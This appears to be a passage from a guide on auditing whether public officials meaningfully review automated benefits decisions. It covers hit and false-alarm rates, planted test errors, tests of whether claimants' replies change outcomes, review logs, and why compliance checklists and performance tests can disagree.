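Officials corrected 30% of the wrong outputs (the hit rate), with a 95% interval of about 20% to 43%. The interval is somewhat too narrow if a few officials reviewed most of the files, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. Officials changed 3% of the correct outputs (the false-alarm rate).

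Both rates are necessary. An official who changed every output would have a perfect hit rate, and one who accepted everything would still be right on 300 of the 360 files. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, combines the two rates using signal detection theory, a method from psychology. The idea is that each file looks more or less suspicious to the official, and wrong ones tend to look more suspicious than correct ones. The sensitivity index, *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

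*d′* = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For these officials, *d′* = −0.52 − (−1.88), or about 1.36. A *d′* of 0 would mean that they changed correct outputs at the same rate as wrong ones.

The formula doesn't work if someone catches none or all of the errors, which happens easily when there are few of them. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of wrong files, and likewise 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of correct files. An official who missed all six planted errors would then have a hit rate of 0.5 ÷ 7, or 7%. Even with this correction, six files are a poor basis for judging that official.

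Officials with a *d′* of 1.36 can tell wrong outputs from correct ones to some extent, but those in this test act only when a file looks very suspicious. If they acted on weaker suspicion, and changed 10% of correct outputs instead of 3%, they would catch about 53% of the wrong ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy and agreement rates hide differences in how much evidence people want before they act. Knowing the difference helps an authority choose a remedy. Officials with a low *d′* probably need better evidence or training, while officials who notice mistakes but rarely act may be avoiding the paperwork for an override.

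Changing outputs on weaker evidence isn't always an improvement, because correct outputs are much more common than wrong ones. If these officials performed the same way on 10,000 real files with a 5% error rate, they would correct 150 of the 500 wrong outputs and wrongly change 285 of the 9,500 correct ones, leaving 635 wrong decisions instead of 500. The review could still be worthwhile if the 150 corrections kept people in their homes and the 285 new mistakes were small overpayments. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold, which multiplies the odds that an output is correct by the harm of changing a correct output relative to the harm of missing a wrong one. At 19 to 1 odds and equal harm, an official should change an output only if the evidence is at least 19 times as likely with a wrong output as with a correct one. If missing a wrong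 refusal is ten times as harmful as changing a correct one, 1.9 times is enough.

The figures from a test won't exactly match how officials review real files. One test file in six contained an error, compared with one real file in twenty, so officials may have been more suspicious than usual.

*Which errors to plant.* An office that plants only arithmetic mistakes will not learn whether officials read letters. Suppose 20 of the 60 errors were visible on the main screen, 20 could be found only by opening a bank record, and 20 only by reading the party's letter. Officials might have caught 13 of the first group, 4 of the second and 1 of the third. The overall catch rate of 30% would hide the fact that they missed 19 of the 20 errors that could be found only in the letters.

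*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with people supervising a programming agent, gave participants tasks with no defect, a blatant defect or a silent one. It separately measured how thorough they thought they had been, what they did to check the work, and whether they fixed the defect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 36-person study of this kind in which people felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal them. A benefits official does much the same when checking the program's addition without ever opening the letter.

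The auditor should never insert an error into a real person's pending claim. Fictional claims, or closed files with the names and details changed, are safer, and the software must block any letter or payment that results. The test files must also count towards the officials' caseload, or real claimants will wait longer because of the test. The EDPS checklist likewise limits planted anomalies to tests that don't harm operators' performance or affect individuals.

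Officials should know that the office plants errors, but not when. The office should generally use the results to fix the procedure rather than to discipline individuals, partly because each person sees so few planted files. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information if the human disagrees with the AI. Its wording doesn't make clear who would mislead whom, so an authority that wants to try this will have to design the exercise itself.

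An office can undermine the test by warning staff or by planting files that are easy to recognise, for example because every claimant has the same postcode. The auditor can compare how long officials spend on planted files and on similar real ones. If they spend six minutes on a planted file and forty seconds on a real one, the hit rate is weak evidence of how they normally work.

### Testing whether the party's words matter

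An official might catch some errors by checking registers and still ignore everything parties write. The auditor can test for this by giving reviewers the same files with and without the party's submission and comparing their decisions.

Suppose the auditor collects 200 proposed refusals to which the claimant replied, and makes a second version of each that looks as if no reply came. Each reviewer gets half their files with the reply and half without, in random order, and never sees both versions of one file. Reviewers change 6 of the 200 refusals when the reply is there and 4 when it isn't. The replies make almost no difference to the rate of changes, which is one percentage point higher with them (95% interval roughly −2 to +4 points).

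Whether this is a bad result depends on what the replies contained. If nearly all the claimants wrote only that they were disappointed, the reviewers were right not to change anything. The test files must therefore include replies that would change the lawful result, and independent officials should read every reply before the test to identify them. If they find 100 such replies in the 200 files, good reviewers would change about 100 more refusals with the replies than without them, whereas these reviewers changed two more.

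*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, gives examples of facts that would suit a test of the official's review. A misplaced comma can make an amount look like fraud, and an address field may be empty because the person's address is protected. According to the draft, reviewers must consider all the relevant data, which can include information the person adds. If they cannot do so, the decision may still count as solely automated, so a poor test result is also evidence on that legal question.

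The files should also include some unconvincing replies. Otherwise reviewers could do well by giving in to everyone who replies, which would be unfair to people who don't.

The reply must also reach the reviewers in the usual way. If the office normally shows officials a summary, handing reviewers the original letters would make the procedure look better than it is. Submitting the test replies through the office's own form would capture any information lost in the form, the database or the summary. If the replies make no difference, the auditor can repeat the test with the original letters to see whether the software or the reviewers are at fault. An office could game the test by choosing only short, clear letters with an obvious answer, so the auditor should choose the files.

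Comparing outcomes doesn't reveal whether officials answer arguments that fail, because the claimant who correctly loses under regulation 12 gets the same refusal in both versions. For such files, the auditor can remove the names from the written reasons, give them to someone who hasn't seen the file, and ask that person to guess whether the party had replied and about what. If the guesses are no better than chance, the reasons don't respond to the party.

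### What the logs can add

These tests take staff time, so most audits will rely partly on records the software already keeps. In its toolkit, the ICO expects authorities to log each override and the reasons for it. An auditor needs the same information about the outputs officials accepted.

*Reading time.* The log may record when an official opened a file and when they confirmed the result. The shortest times on files with long submissions are more useful than the average, because an official can't read a 600-word letter in nine seconds. The total also has to fit within the time available for reviews in the working day. Recorded times can overstate how long officials spent reading, since they can leave files open during lunch, and software may lock the "confirm" button for two minutes whether or not they are reading.

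If the access log shows that an official never opened a letter, that is strong evidence that the official did not read it. A log showing that every document was opened is weaker evidence of review, because an official who knows that managers check the log can click on each attachment and close it again, or use a program to do so.

An auditor can look for copied reasons by searching for paragraphs that recur in many decisions. Repeated statements of the law are harmless, but a repeated sentence about "your comments" is suspicious if the parties' comments were different. A language model can now vary the wording of each paragraph, so this search is becoming less reliable. The auditor can also check whether the reasons mention facts that appear only in the party's submission. That check is harder to defeat, although a model can copy those facts too.

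*Differences between reviewers.* If the office assigns files at random, officials should have fairly similar override rates. Suppose each official handles 500 files and the average rate is 3%. Chance alone would put most of them between about 8 and 22 overrides. An official with none and another with 45 are probably reviewing differently, but the counts don't show who is reviewing better. To find out, the auditor can have both decide the same planted files. A manager who tells everyone to aim for 15 overrides will remove the difference without improving any decisions.

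Logs of this kind show, at best, activity that *Looks Fine to Me* classifies as behavioural oversight. People can open every document and still miss the mistake, so logs are better evidence that a review didn't happen than that one worked. They also help the auditor decide which files to examine.

### Why checklists and performance tests can disagree

Research on testing compliance with human oversight rules is at an early stage. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods for the EU's AI Act, ranging from checklists to experiments. A typical checklist would cover whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs and overrode them correctly.

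Checklists are quick to complete and easy to repeat, but an authority can satisfy every item without its officials catching any errors. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), for example, includes a check that a human operator can take control of the system at any time. The benefits office would pass because its override button works, even if nobody has ever pressed it. The EDPS checklist includes error detection rates and planted anomalies, but an office could tick the box for measuring its detection rate even if that rate were only 30%. The EDPS says the list is for self-assessment and isn't a formal compliance tool. The Dutch authority also said that its draft was not a checklist. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) announced the authority's guidelines that July.

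Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that performance tests require expertise in psychology, may not apply to other settings, and might need repeating whenever the software or staff change. Some requirements, such as fairness, have no agreed right answer to test against. The researchers also worry that, without concrete standards, an authority could justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

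They suggest adding an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That would save money, but it could miss the benefits office, which clearly passes the checklist because it has the button, the training and the warning notice. When people could lose their homes because of a decision, the authority should plant some errors even if it passes the checklist.

An office can also fail the checklist but pass the test. In a small office with no written oversight policy, two experienced officials might read every letter and catch most mistakes. The missing policy would still matter, because their good performance might end when one of them retires or the caseload doubles. A test also measures performance only under the conditions in which it takes place. Officials who catch 80% of planted errors in a quiet week may catch far fewer when they have 140 files a day.

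Officials who have no power to correct mistakes don't meet the ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement, even if a test shows that they recognise every one. A test should therefore record separately whether officials noticed an error and whether they managed to change the result.

Nobody has established what hit rate is good enough. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report on a seminar where researchers from several fields proposed comparing a system's performance with and without oversight. One working group concluded that deciding when oversight is sufficient requires a normative judgment, because legal criteria alone aren't enough. An authority should make that judgment publicly before the test. If it sees a 30% hit rate first, it will be tempted to call 30% acceptable. In its toolkit, the ICO similarly expects a test plan that states the sample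 size, target accuracy and tolerances.

Evidence from real workplaces is also thin. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, finds that independent evaluations of oversight have mostly used simulated conditions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a leading academic framework for effective oversight does not empirically validate a universal test. Commercial and academic tools for checking compliance with the AI Act don't provide this evidence either. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) finds that only four of the tools it examined covered record-keeping, without which an auditor has no logs to examine.

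Until better standards exist, an auditor can start with whatever looks suspicious in the records and choose the check that would rule out an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Check that separates them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials almost never change an output | The program is almost never wrong | Have other officials decide a random sample again without seeing the output |
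| Officials change many outputs | The program is often wrong and they are correcting it | Decide the changed cases again and count how many changes were right |
| Officials miss most planted errors | The test files lacked evidence that officials normally have | Repeat the test with the evidence in its usual place |
| Results are the same with and without the party's submission | The submissions contained nothing that could change the result | Use submissions that independent officials have found decisive |
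| An official confirms files within seconds | The official read them earlier, or the parties sent nothing | Check earlier access times and look only at files with submissions |
| Nobody opened the party's letter | The official read a paper copy or spoke to the party | Look for a note made before the decision that mentions what the party said |
| Many decisions contain the same reasons | The same rule applied to the same facts | Compare decisions in which the parties raised different points |
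| One official overrides far more often than colleagues | That official gets the harder cases | Give all of them the same set of files |
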